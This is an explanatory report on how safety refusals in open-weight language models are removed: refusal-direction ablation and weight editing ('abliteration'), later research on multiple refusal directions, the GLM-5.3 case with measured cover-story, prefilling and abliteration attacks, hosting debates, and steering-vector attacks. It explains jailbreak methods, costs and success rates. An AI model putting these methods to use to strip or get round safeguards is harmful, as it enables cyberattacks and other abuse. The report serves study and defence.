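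The reverse test added r to the activations while the model read and answered harmless instructions. Models that normally answer such instructions refused them. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Ablation alone could have stopped refusals by breaking something that refusal depends on. Since adding r also produces refusals, r is much more likely to carry the refusal signal itself.

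An attacker could also subtract r from every activation instead of ablating it, which suppresses refusal about equally well but does more damage. In the two-dimensional example, the component along the direction is 5.8 for the harmful mean and 0.8 for the harmless mean. Subtracting the full difference of 5 brings harmful requests down to 0.8, where harmless ones normally lie, but pushes harmless requests to −4.2, a value that never occurred in training. Ablation sets both to zero. Arditi and colleagues measured the damage by how badly the modified Llama 3 8B predicted text that the unmodified model had generated. The error rose from 0.195 to 0.213 with ablation and to 0.441 with subtraction.

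### From activations to weights

Ablation as described so far needs software that intervenes while the model runs. Arditi and colleagues showed that a permanent change to the weights has exactly the same effect. Each component of the network adds a vector Wt to the residual stream, where t holds the component's internal values and W is a matrix of weights. Weight orthogonalization replaces every matrix that writes to the stream with

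W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

which removes from each column of W its component along r.

Suppose the stream holds the ablated activation (0.8, −0.6), and a layer with a single internal value t = 1 adds its column (1, 2). The sum is (1.8, 1.4), which has a component of 2.2 along r = (0.6, 0.8), and ablating it gives (0.48, −0.36). Editing the column in advance gives the same result. The column's component along r is also 2.2, so the edited column is (1, 2) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.24), and adding it to (0.8, −0.6) gives (0.48, −0.36). If the original token vectors have no component along r and no layer adds one, the stream never has a component along r to ablate.

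The result is a model file of the same size that runs in ordinary software and needs no special prompt. This kind of permanent edit is popularly called abliteration. It requires a list of harmful requests but no harmful answers or further training, and the computing cost less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model.

### How it compared with other jailbreaks

HarmBench is a standard test for comparing jailbreaks, and Arditi and colleagues used 159 of its harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates in per cent, measured with HarmBench's own classifier. "General" jailbreaks use the same method for every request, while GCG uses gradients to search for a new string of text for each one.

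| Model | No jailbreak | Best other general jailbreak | GCG | Direction removed | Direction removed, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 20.0 | 34.5 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 13.0 | 28.0 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 15.2 | 36.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 73.3 | 79.5 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 75.5 | 83.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 42.2 | not tested | 78.0 | 79.2 |

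On the Qwen models, one edit worked about as well as a separate search for every request. On Llama 2, it did poorly when the model was given a system prompt, a standing instruction that a developer places before every conversation. Without that prompt, the edit's success rate on the 7B model rose from 22.6% to 79.9%. An attacker who has the weights can leave out the system prompt, so the higher figure describes the real threat better.

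Llama 2 apparently responds more strongly than Qwen to system prompts in general, so the difference in results is probably not due only to the wording of their default prompts. Llama 2's default prompt contains explicit safety rules, while Qwen's only tells the model to be helpful. But when the researchers gave Llama 2's prompt to the edited Qwen models, the attack's success rate fell only from 79.2% to 75.5% for the 7B model and from 84.3% to 78.0% for the 14B model. Across 12 different system prompts, the success rate averaged 30.0% on Llama 2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and 76.7% on Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

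This result fits poorly with the paper's title. Even with the direction removed from every layer, a plain-language instruction could still restore most of Llama 2's refusals. So at least one family of models had another route to refusal that the ablation left intact.

### What the edit did to other abilities

Many jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, so they are less useful to an attacker. To check whether their edit did the same, Arditi and colleagues gave the original and edited models several standard tests, including MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science), GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table shows the change in percentage points for the largest model of each family and for Qwen 7B, the main exception.

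| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |
| Qwen 7B | −2.0 | +0.3 | −6.3 | −3.7 |

Most changes on the first three tests are too small to distinguish from noise. But Qwen 7B's drop on GSM8K, from 48.1% to 41.8%, is large enough to distinguish from noise, so the edit can harm a model's general abilities.

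TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many of the benchmark's questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where a good answer often rejects the premise. One question assumes that the government is hiding the truth about alien spacecraft. The original Llama 3 8B replied that there is no conclusive evidence of alien ships. The edited model treated the question as an open mystery and listed reasons why a government might keep such a secret. Correcting a false premise seems to rely partly on the same direction as refusing a harmful request, so deleting that direction to stop refusals also makes the model worse at correcting false premises.

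### Cones of directions

A difference of means always returns exactly one vector for a given layer and position, however many directions the model uses. Finding a vector that works therefore does not show that it is the only one. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions in another way. They started from a random vector and used gradients to improve it, minimising

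L = λ₁L_ablate + λ₂L_add + λ₃L_retain

The first term is small when the model answers harmful requests with the vector ablated. The second is small when the model refuses harmless requests with the vector added. The third penalises any change that ablation makes to the model's answers to harmless requests, and the three λs weight the terms.

The resulting directions suppressed refusal about as well as the difference of means and had milder side effects. Ablating the difference of means lowered Gemma 2 9B's TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it to 56.7. Across seven models, the drop in score was 40% smaller on average with the optimised directions. Part of the damage to truthfulness therefore came from using an imprecise direction, and a more careful attacker can avoid that part.

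They then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. A cone with basis vectors b₁ to bₙ contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. With b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), it covers the quarter of the plane where both entries are zero or more. The direction (0.6, 0.8) belongs to it, but (0.6, −0.8) does not. The restriction on signs is there because a negative amount of one basis vector could cancel the effect of another. All the tested models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families had refusal cones of up to five dimensions. The weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models.

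The five basis vectors of a five-dimensional cone could still all belong to one mechanism. They are orthogonal, meaning that their dot products are zero, but this guarantees independence only within a single layer. Suppose an activation is (2, 3), and the next layer adds half of the second entry to the first. Normally the activation becomes (3.5, 3). If someone first ablates the second direction, the activation becomes (2, 0) and the next layer doesn't change it, so the first entry ends up at 2 instead of 3.5. Wollschläger and colleagues found that, in practice, ablating one refusal direction weakened an orthogonal one in later layers.

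They therefore set a stricter condition, which they call representational independence: ablating either direction must leave the model's expression of the other unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this condition and still suppressed refusal when ablated, though each new one had a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together worked better, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference of means. Ablating several differences of means from different layers brought no such gain.

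An optimiser can find vectors that control a model even if the model never uses them itself. Wollschläger and colleagues partly answered this objection by searching for input text that would suppress one of the independent directions. The text they found did so, and it jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as ablating that direction. This shows that prompts can suppress the direction, but not that ordinary refusals depend on it. They also trained all their directions to produce the same target answers, generated with the difference of means, so they may have missed other kinds of mechanism.

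### Several related directions

In *SOM Directions are Better than One*, Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025) doubted that the directions should be orthogonal. In their view, refusal occupies a curved region of activation space, and several similar directions each capture part of it. They replaced the mean of the harmful activations with a self-organising map, a grid of points that training spreads over the data while keeping neighbours on the grid close together. Subtracting the mean of the harmless activations from each point gives a candidate direction. They proved that a map with a single point converges to approximately the mean of the harmful activations, so the original method is a special case. An automated search then chose the combination of two to seven directions that suppressed refusal best.

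The table shows success rates in per cent on the same 159 HarmBench requests for six of the eight models. The last model is a version of Mistral 7B that its developers trained to resist jailbreaks by disrupting its internal representations of harmful content.

| Model | No edit | Difference of means | Best optimised direction | Several directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.3 | 59.1 |
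| Llama 3 8B | 0.0 | 15.1 | 32.1 | 88.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 43.4 | 81.1 | 83.0 | 88.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 45.6 | 74.8 | 45.9 | 91.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2 | 38.9 | 91.8 | 96.3 |
| Mistral 7B, hardened | 0.0 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 25.8 |

Removing several directions outperformed removing one on all eight models, and the chosen directions were often closely aligned with each other. In Llama 2 7B, removing seven directions reduced the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests from 8.82 to 2.18, so the model largely stopped representing the two kinds of request differently.

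The size of the advantage from removing several directions is less certain. Piras and colleagues got a success rate of zero on Llama 2 7B where Arditi and colleagues had reported 22.6%. Their unedited Qwen 7B already complied with 43.4% of requests, compared with 7.0% in the earlier paper, so the two set-ups must differ in some important way. The search also tried many combinations of directions and kept the most successful. The main results include no single direction chosen by the same search, so some of the gain could come from the search instead of the number of directions. But on Llama 2 7B, the success rate rose from 7.5% with two directions to 59.1% with seven. Four of those six searches had the same budget, and their results still rose from 45.9% to 59.1%, which is hard to explain by selection alone.

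### Different reasons for refusing

Chat models also decline harmless requests, which they may be unable to fulfill or which may lack essential information. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, incomplete questions and questions that treat the model as a person. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors of length one, which is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

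Most pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6, or angles of roughly 53 to 66 degrees, and some were nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions almost always have a similarity close to 0, so these vectors are clearly distinct but have much in common.

Adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. As the strength increased, the models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusals. A direction derived from questions about the model as a person made the models stress that they are not human, while directions from safety categories made them talk about harm or illegality. Part of the similarity in refusal rates is unavoidable, because the main comparison uses strengths at which the models refused nearly everything, leaving little room for the directions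 to differ. But weaker settings gave the same general pattern, with refusals rising more slowly for some of the categories unrelated to safety.

An analysis with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into recognisable features, suggests a reason. A small set of features is active across all kinds of refusal, and many more are active in only one or a few categories.

Suppose each category's refusal direction is an equal mix of a shared core and a part of its own, and the separate parts are perpendicular to each other and to the core. Any two category directions then have a cosine of 0.5. Adding one unit of the first raises the component along the second by 0.5, so inducing refusal in one category also promotes it in the others. Ablation transfers less well. If an activation of length one points along the second direction, ablating the first reduces its component along the second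 only from 1 to 0.75. Ablating the shared core would reduce it to 0.5.

Ablating a direction computed from a single category usually reversed fewer than a quarter of a model's refusals of harmful requests. Ablating one computed from a mixture of all 11 categories reversed 87.1% in Qwen 7B, 69.5% in Llama 3 8B and 81.1% in Gemma 2 9B. The results for the general safety direction look odd. It should resemble the original refusal direction most closely, but ablating it reversed only 12.5%, 14.1% and 1.8% of refusals in the same three models. Joad and colleagues nevertheless describe its ablation as suppressing safety refusals, and Arditi and colleagues had removed almost all refusals from Qwen 7B and Llama 3 8B with one such vector in a closely equivalent test. Each of the 11 directions was computed from only 32 prompts of each kind, so the safety direction may be a poor estimate. The evidence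 that the directions share a component is stronger than the evidence that ablating a safety direction alone fails to remove refusals.

### The same direction in other languages

Removing a refusal direction computed from English prompts also weakens refusal in other languages, which suggests that refusal is not tied to English phrases. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) translated harmful and harmless prompts into 13 other languages and tested 572 harmful ones in each. Ablating the English direction greatly increased compliance in every language where the model normally refused. Directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts also worked, and compliance approached or exceeded 90% in nearly all the other languages.

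Yoruba was different because there was less refusal to remove. Llama 3.1 8B already complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba, compared with 1.9% in English. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the English direction raised compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%. Adding the direction lowered compliance to 28% in Yoruba, but to zero in most other languages.

The refusal directions for different languages are nearly parallel, which explains why they are interchangeable. However, models separate harmful from harmless requests more clearly in some languages than in others. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German on a measure of separation where 1 means the two groups are perfectly distinct. The harmful requests that were not refused, even without ablation, lay between the two groups. A model can therefore have the same refusal mechanism in every language and still fail to trigger it.

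These experiments also help interpret the weak results for single directions in other studies. Wang and colleagues got very high compliance from Llama 3.1 8B by ablating one difference-of-means direction, while the other two groups got about 15% on the closely related Llama 3 8B. The groups used different tests and judges, but they also used different prompts and procedures for choosing a direction. A low success rate for one vector doesn't establish that no good one exists, because the researchers may have picked a poor one.

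### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

The original contrast left open whether the direction represents harm or refusal. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two by examining a model's mistakes, such as harmful requests that it accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the user's request, activations for accepted harmful requests were similar to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the full prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, they were similar to those for other accepted requests. Activations at the first position mostly reflect whether the request is harmful, and those at the second mostly reflect whether the model will refuse.

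Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". A harmful request then called for a word that sounds like agreement instead of refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which suggests that the model still classified the request as harmless.

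The overlap between the two directions varies by layer. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *HARC* that the directions are closely aligned in the middle layers of Llama 3.1 8B and nearly perpendicular in late ones. They found a similar pattern in five model families. Where the directions are closely aligned, ablating one also removes most of the other, so an experiment that ablates a single vector throughout the network can't show which of the two it has disabled.

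If the refusal direction partly represents harm, that may also explain a puzzling result in the original paper. Arditi and colleagues looked for the direction in four base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions or refuse. Base models seldom refuse anything, yet harmful prompts activated the direction in them almost as they did in the finished chat models. A model could learn from ordinary text which requests are harmful, and safety training could then connect that knowledge to refusing.

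Because models represent harmfulness and refusal separately, attackers can target either or both. Chua and colleagues compared three kinds of jailbreak prompt that need no access to the weights. Prompts that assign the model a persona suppressed the refusal direction but left harmfulness active. Reworded requests suppressed harmfulness instead, and requests disguised as computer code suppressed both. Once the model began answering, its activations again showed signs of harmful content, most clearly after the first two kinds of prompt, but usually too late to keep it from complying.

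### What survives of the single direction

The evidence mostly supports the claim about control. In many open-weight models, deleting one well-chosen direction suppresses most refusals of harmful requests, in many languages and with little loss of ability. Clear exceptions include Llama 2, which kept refusing under its default system prompt, and the hardened Mistral, which refused only slightly less often.

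The strong claim that a single direction controls refusal does not hold. Other directions can also switch refusal off, removing several often works better than removing one, and recognising harm is at least partly separate from declining to help. Joad and colleagues' shared core plausibly reconciles these findings with the original experiment. A difference of means over many kinds of harmful request would mostly pick up what the refusals of those requests have in common, and removing that would weaken all of them.

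An attacker needs only the claim about control to be true, but a developer who guarded only the original direction would leave the other directions exposed. Neither can assume that the results apply to the most capable systems, because all these experiments used open-weight models with about 72 billion parameters or fewer. Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not extend to larger or proprietary models.

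## Models with refusal removed, from 2024 to 2026

Arditi and colleagues first described their method for removing refusal in a post on the forum LessWrong in late April 2024, before their paper came out in June. Within weeks, hobbyists were using it on open-weight chat models and had named it abliteration, a blend of "ablation" and "obliterate". They later wrote tools that automate the process, so a person with enough computing power can now remove a model's refusals without knowing what an activation is. Many hobbyists share their modified models on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can upload or download models.

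One of the paper's authors wrote in an online forum comment that they had counted more than 2,000 models with refusal removed. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged "abliterated", "uncensored" or "heretic" (the name of an automated tool) in July 2026.

These two numbers don't give a growth rate, because the second covers a wider group. People can make an "uncensored" model by retraining it instead of deleting a direction, and several uploads may be copies of one model in different formats. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a November 2026 scan of about 3.27 million public models on the site, so the tagged models make up roughly 0.2%. Neither count measures how many people use these models, or for what.

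How dangerous a model is without refusals also depends on its abilities. In July 2026, the American and British AI safety institutes tested Kimi K3, then the leading open-weight model, on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can write code that exploits software flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 tasks. The best closed models reached it on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off. Someone who removed Kimi K3's refusals would have gained little help with this kind of attack, but a stronger open-weight model came out a month later.

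### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

The Chinese company Z.ai, known at home as Zhipu AI, launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. It has 753 billion parameters, and Z.ai made it by further training the previous version, GLM-5.2, partly on tasks that rewarded finding security flaws. Its ability to exploit flaws rose more than the developers had intended, with its ExploitBench score going from 24.4% to 54.4% in Z.ai's own tests.

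Z.ai therefore opened the model to customers but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. It also promised to reserve the most sensitive cybersecurity functions for verified users, according to a news story by Baptista and Chen. A company can enforce that restriction on its own servers, but once the weights are public, only the model's tendency to refuse keeps unverified users from using those functions.

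There were already reasons to doubt that this tendency would hold. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had called the previous model's performance on safeguards and security "mixed" in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*. Three days after the launch of GLM-5.3, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which sells competing models, warned that open-weight models with such skills would probably make the threat from hackers grow much faster.

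The weights came out at the end of August, together with those of a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash. On 4 September, *we have a year to fix security everywhere*, by the programmer jyn (2026), described a version of Flash with its refusals removed that was already online. The makers of the modified version said it refused none of 320 harmful test requests. Modified versions of the full model also appeared within days.

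The full model needs data-centre hardware, but jyn estimated that Flash would run at home on $5,000 to $15,000 of equipment. So whatever Z.ai added to the model's refusals during the two weeks delayed people who wanted an unrestricted copy by days at most.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and doesn't release their weights, published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* on 29 September. In this analysis, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that three simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Only the technique that succeeded in 100% of tests involves removing refusal. Vonk (2026) gives the results for each technique in *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post that summarises the analysis.

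| Technique | GLM-5.3 complied | Against Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Cover story: telling the model that the attack is an authorised exercise | 64% | Tried, and Claude refused |
| Prefilling: writing the start of the model's reasoning, as if it had already agreed | 92% | Impossible, because Anthropic's interface doesn't allow it |
| Abliteration | 100% | Impossible, because the weights are secret |

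Anthropic ran each variant 50 times, so the percentages correspond to 32, 46 and 50 runs. The four-run gap between prefilling and abliteration could be due to chance. The cover story worked less often, but it is free and a user can repeat it. If attempts are independent, GLM-5.3 would refuse three times in a row about 5% of the time (0.36 × 0.36 × 0.36).

In a second test, Anthropic gave the model plainly harmful requests without any trick in the prompt, so the results show the effect of the edit more clearly. The original model refused over 90% of the requests, and the edited version refused 2% to 12%.

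The edit took Anthropic about 2,200 hours of GPU time and cost roughly $4,400, which a small criminal group could afford. Arditi and colleagues had needed less than $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model. GLM-5.3 is about eleven times as large, but that explains only a small part of the difference. Trial and error probably explains some of the rest, since Anthropic estimates that an experienced team would need only about 600 hours, or $1,200.

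Fasano and colleagues also write, correctly, that these attacks did not succeed against Claude models with safeguards. But of the three attacks, only the cover story tested how Claude itself behaves. The other two failed because Anthropic controls the interface and keeps the weights, and anyone who stole the weights could use both.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and evidence that open weights are dangerous helps companies that keep theirs closed. Vonk, who usually argues for running models locally, raises this interest and adds that the concern can be both "genuine" and "convenient". He also points out that Anthropic describes the model as released without meaningful safeguards but leaves out Z.ai's two-week delay.

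People who upload modified models report similarly low refusal rates. One claims that an edited GLM-5.3 refuses 7.5% of harmful requests, which is within Anthropic's range. The uploaders also want to show that their edits work, which makes their reports weaker as confirmation. The academic experiments on smaller models support the general result better, because the people who ran them had less at stake.

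### How capable the model is

Removing refusal from GLM-5.3 is worthwhile only if the model is good at something a closed model would refuse to do. Three organisations published ExploitBench results for it.

| Who ran the test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison model | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | 54.4% | 78.0% (Claude Mythos 5) | The benchmark score |
| Anthropic | 12% | 14% (Claude Mythos Preview) | Complete exploits, as a share of 410 attempts |
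| CAISI | 61.1% | 100% (best US result) | Best of three attempts at each task, with partial credit |

Differences in scoring explain much of the gap between 12% and 61%. CAISI gives a good score to a model that gets halfway to an exploit on most tasks, while Anthropic gives it no credit. Anthropic's count is more relevant to an attacker who needs a working exploit, although an attacker can also try more than once.

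The two assessments are consistent about how close GLM-5.3 is to the best models, although they compare it with different ones. Anthropic found it almost level with Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered too dangerous to release to the public. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, and the best closed models had since overtaken it. CAISI, in an assessment published on 17 September, called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model so far for cyberattacks, but put it about four months behind the best American models. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap somewhat wider, using an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI.

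Other tests used tasks closer to real attacks. An Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a copy of a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that reads files from a visitor's computer. Flash turned a known flaw in Chrome into a working chain of exploits in eight hours for $20.40. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

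### What removal costs in ability

An edit that stops refusals but damages the model would be much less useful to an attacker. Anthropic found no drop in the edited model's performance on science questions. This agrees with the earlier tests by Arditi and colleagues, in which most scores barely changed.

However, science questions are short, and building an exploit can take hours and hundreds of steps. Suppose an edit makes a model fail one extra time in every hundred steps. Its score on single questions would fall by about one point, which is too small to distinguish from noise on most tests. But if each such failure ends the attempt, the model would complete a hundred-step task only 37% as often as before (0.99¹⁰⁰). Testing whether removing refusal makes a model less reliable in this way would require running the same exploit tests on the original and the edited model, using a prompt that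 gets both to cooperate.

Uploaders advertise refusal rates, but a rate of zero means only that the model never declined. Its answers may still have been wrong or useless. Anthropic's 100% figure has a similar limit, because it measures whether the model went along with a simulated attack. In a different test, the model produced a complete exploit in 12% of attempts. A headline that combines the two numbers can easily make readers think the modified model succeeds at every attack.

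Some uploaders claim more than a lack of refusals. The makers of one modified GLM-5.3 say they have tested it on writing working ransomware and programs that record what a victim types. If that's correct, the test is better evidence of the danger than any refusal rate, though such programs are far easier to write than a new browser exploit.

### Buying access to an unrestricted model

People who don't own the hardware can rent a modified model. Mills (2026) reported in *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* that in September 2026 a company began offering open-weight models with refusal removed for $20 a month. The company markets the service for security testing and generating training data, and its website advertises a version of GLM-5.3.

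Mills also reports that independent testers used the service to strip the safeguards from major models in under ten minutes. This is plausible for much smaller models, or for customers who switch to a model the company has already edited. It can't apply to the process Anthropic used on GLM-5.3, which took 600 hours of GPU time and would need 3,600 GPUs running at once to finish in ten minutes.

A hosted service is easier to use than a downloaded model, because the customer needs neither equipment nor technical skill. But unlike a downloaded model, it is run by a company that can see what its customers ask for and close their accounts. A court or a payment provider can also put pressure on that company.

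### Hugging Face's policy

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals doesn't clearly fall under that rule, since its maker may have designed it only to answer everything. The rule depends on a model's purpose, and for most uploads the only evidence of purpose is the uploader's description.

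It has been hard to predict which models Hugging Face will remove. In early October 2026, it removed a modified GLM-5.3 whose uploader stated in the title that it was for offensive cyber operations. When Stokel-Walker looked in November, a second modified GLM-5.3 from the same uploader was still there, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other models openly marketed for attacks also remained, including the one whose makers mention ransomware, so such marketing does not by itself explain the removal. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

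Even if Hugging Face enforced its rule consistently, uploaders could get around it by changing a title. A rule based on what a model can do would be harder to avoid, but Hugging Face would have to test uploads and decide whether the rule also covered the original GLM-5.3, which complied with 64% of attacks after a simple lie. Nvidia, which agreed to buy Hugging Face in 2026, also has an interest in what the platform allows. It sells the chips that run these models, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants American companies to release more of them.

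### Arguments over sharing modified models

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool behind the "heretic" tag, regards refusal training as censorship. He thinks removing it just turns a model into "an answering machine", and that what people do with the answers is a separate matter. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* that Weidmann also says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. Nobody has offered figures to support or refute that claim.

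The best practical argument for removing refusal comes from security work. Testers have to write exploits to find out whether a flaw is serious, and a model trained to refuse can't easily tell them from criminals. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey who is otherwise critical of unrestricted models, accepts that they help professionals investigate flaws. Chat models also refuse some clearly harmless requests, and a person who runs a model at home may reasonably object to a company's rules about what it will discuss.

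Many supporters of open models also care about who controls the technology. According to a Newsroom America report on the dispute (2026), Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute considers preventing concentrated power the clearest argument for open models. This argument supports releasing weights. It doesn't require anyone to distribute copies with the refusals removed, though releasing the weights makes such copies possible.

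Woodward concedes that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but he sees a large difference between that and offering everyone a model with them already removed. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told Stokel-Walker that abliterated models were "certainly problematic". Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits don't outweigh the risks, and stresses that people lose control of a model once they release it.

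Both sides of the dispute over sharing models with refusal removed tend to argue about skilled users, whom sharing affects least. A security firm or a well-organised gang can spend a few thousand dollars and remove refusal itself. Sharing the finished models mostly affects people who couldn't or wouldn't do that, including curious hobbyists, small security teams and unskilled criminals. The size of each group is an empirical question, and it matters more to the dispute than whether the method has legitimate uses, which almost everyone accepts.

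Defenders can also get powerful help without a public model that answers everyone. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview under a programme called Project Glasswing, and Fasano and colleagues credit it with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But the company decides who gets access, and an independent researcher or a small firm in a country it doesn't serve may never be included.

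Andy Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn". He would like researchers to look for something between models that their developers fully control and models with almost every restriction removed, so that users could adapt a model without losing all of its safeguards.

### How much harm there has been

On 6 October 2026, more than a month after the release of the weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in his newsletter that the warnings had not come true. He saw little public evidence that much had changed, and thought the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview's weights had been accidentally released in April. According to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, nobody had by then publicly attributed a serious attack to the model, and Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models.

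Over the following weeks, researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people began to speak of a "Black October". On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his earlier post but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was the wrong word for an expensive and difficult change in how the industry has to secure its software. He still expected people to manage the change, but noted that he is not a security expert.

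He is calm mainly because an exploit is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could copy files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. A criminal with the same exploit would still have to put the site online, attract victims and use the stolen files before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw. This is a fair point about the speed of harm, but it is less reassuring about the total amount, because criminals were already doing those other things before they had help with the exploit.

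The surge in disclosures doesn't settle the matter either. Defenders also use AI to find flaws, and once they report and fix a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against updated systems. Lambert connects the month's events with AI models in general. To blame abliteration for them, someone would have to show that attackers used a modified copy of an open-weight model and that a cover story would not have worked on the original.

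That evidence may never exist, even if such attacks are common. When a criminal uses a closed model, its developer may notice and publish a report. A criminal who runs a downloaded model leaves no record with anyone, and the finished exploit doesn't show which model wrote it. An immediate catastrophe would have been hard to miss, so two months without a public attribution is good evidence against one, but it is weak evidence about ordinary crime.

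The harm is easier to trace in one case, where the likely victims are people who wanted an unrestricted model. In late November 2026, Faisal, a security researcher, found five models on Hugging Face that carried either a hidden Windows program for taking remote control of a computer or malicious instructions in the template that formats conversations. The largest campaign consisted of two models advertised as uncensored. Users had downloaded the five models 2,428 times, though Faisal doesn't say how many computers the attackers reached. Hugging Face disabled all five, but a copy of one was still available on another site.

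## Steering vectors and sparse features that weaken safety training

Activation steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights, whereas abliteration permanently removes one behaviour from the weights. Steering replaces an activation x with x′ = x + a·v, where v is the steering vector and a is its strength. Researchers developed it to adjust a model's tone, honesty or willingness to refuse without retraining the model or filling its prompt with instructions. A developer can store many vectors and change their strength from one answer to the next.

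Directional ablation doesn't change an activation that has no component along the chosen direction, whereas steering adds the same vector every time. Steering can therefore introduce a behaviour as well as suppress one. Weak steering has no visible effect, and very strong steering turns the output into gibberish.

### Attacks with steering vectors

*Trojan Activation Attack* (Wang and Shu, 2023) describes an early attack of this kind. In the paper's scenario, an attacker adds a hidden steering vector to an open-weight model and releases it on a sharing site or through an online service, where people use it without knowing about the vector. Wang and Shu built the vector from the average difference between the activations for a chat model's own answers and those for answers from a "teacher", usually a version of the model without safety training. The attack pushes activations towards the teacher's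 side.

On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the attack cut Vicuna 7B's refusal rate from 81.9% to 1.7%, but Llama 2 7B's only from 75.6% to 48.3%. GCG, the gradient search that Arditi and colleagues also used for comparison, left Vicuna refusing 2% of requests and Llama 2 refusing 16%. Steering was therefore no better at breaking refusal, but it took much less computing time, because GCG needed about three hours for a single prompt, while one vector works on every prompt. Steering also raised Llama 2's share of toxic answers to prompts about minority groups from 2.7% to 83.0%, and lowered its share of TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative from 65.5% to 55.3%.

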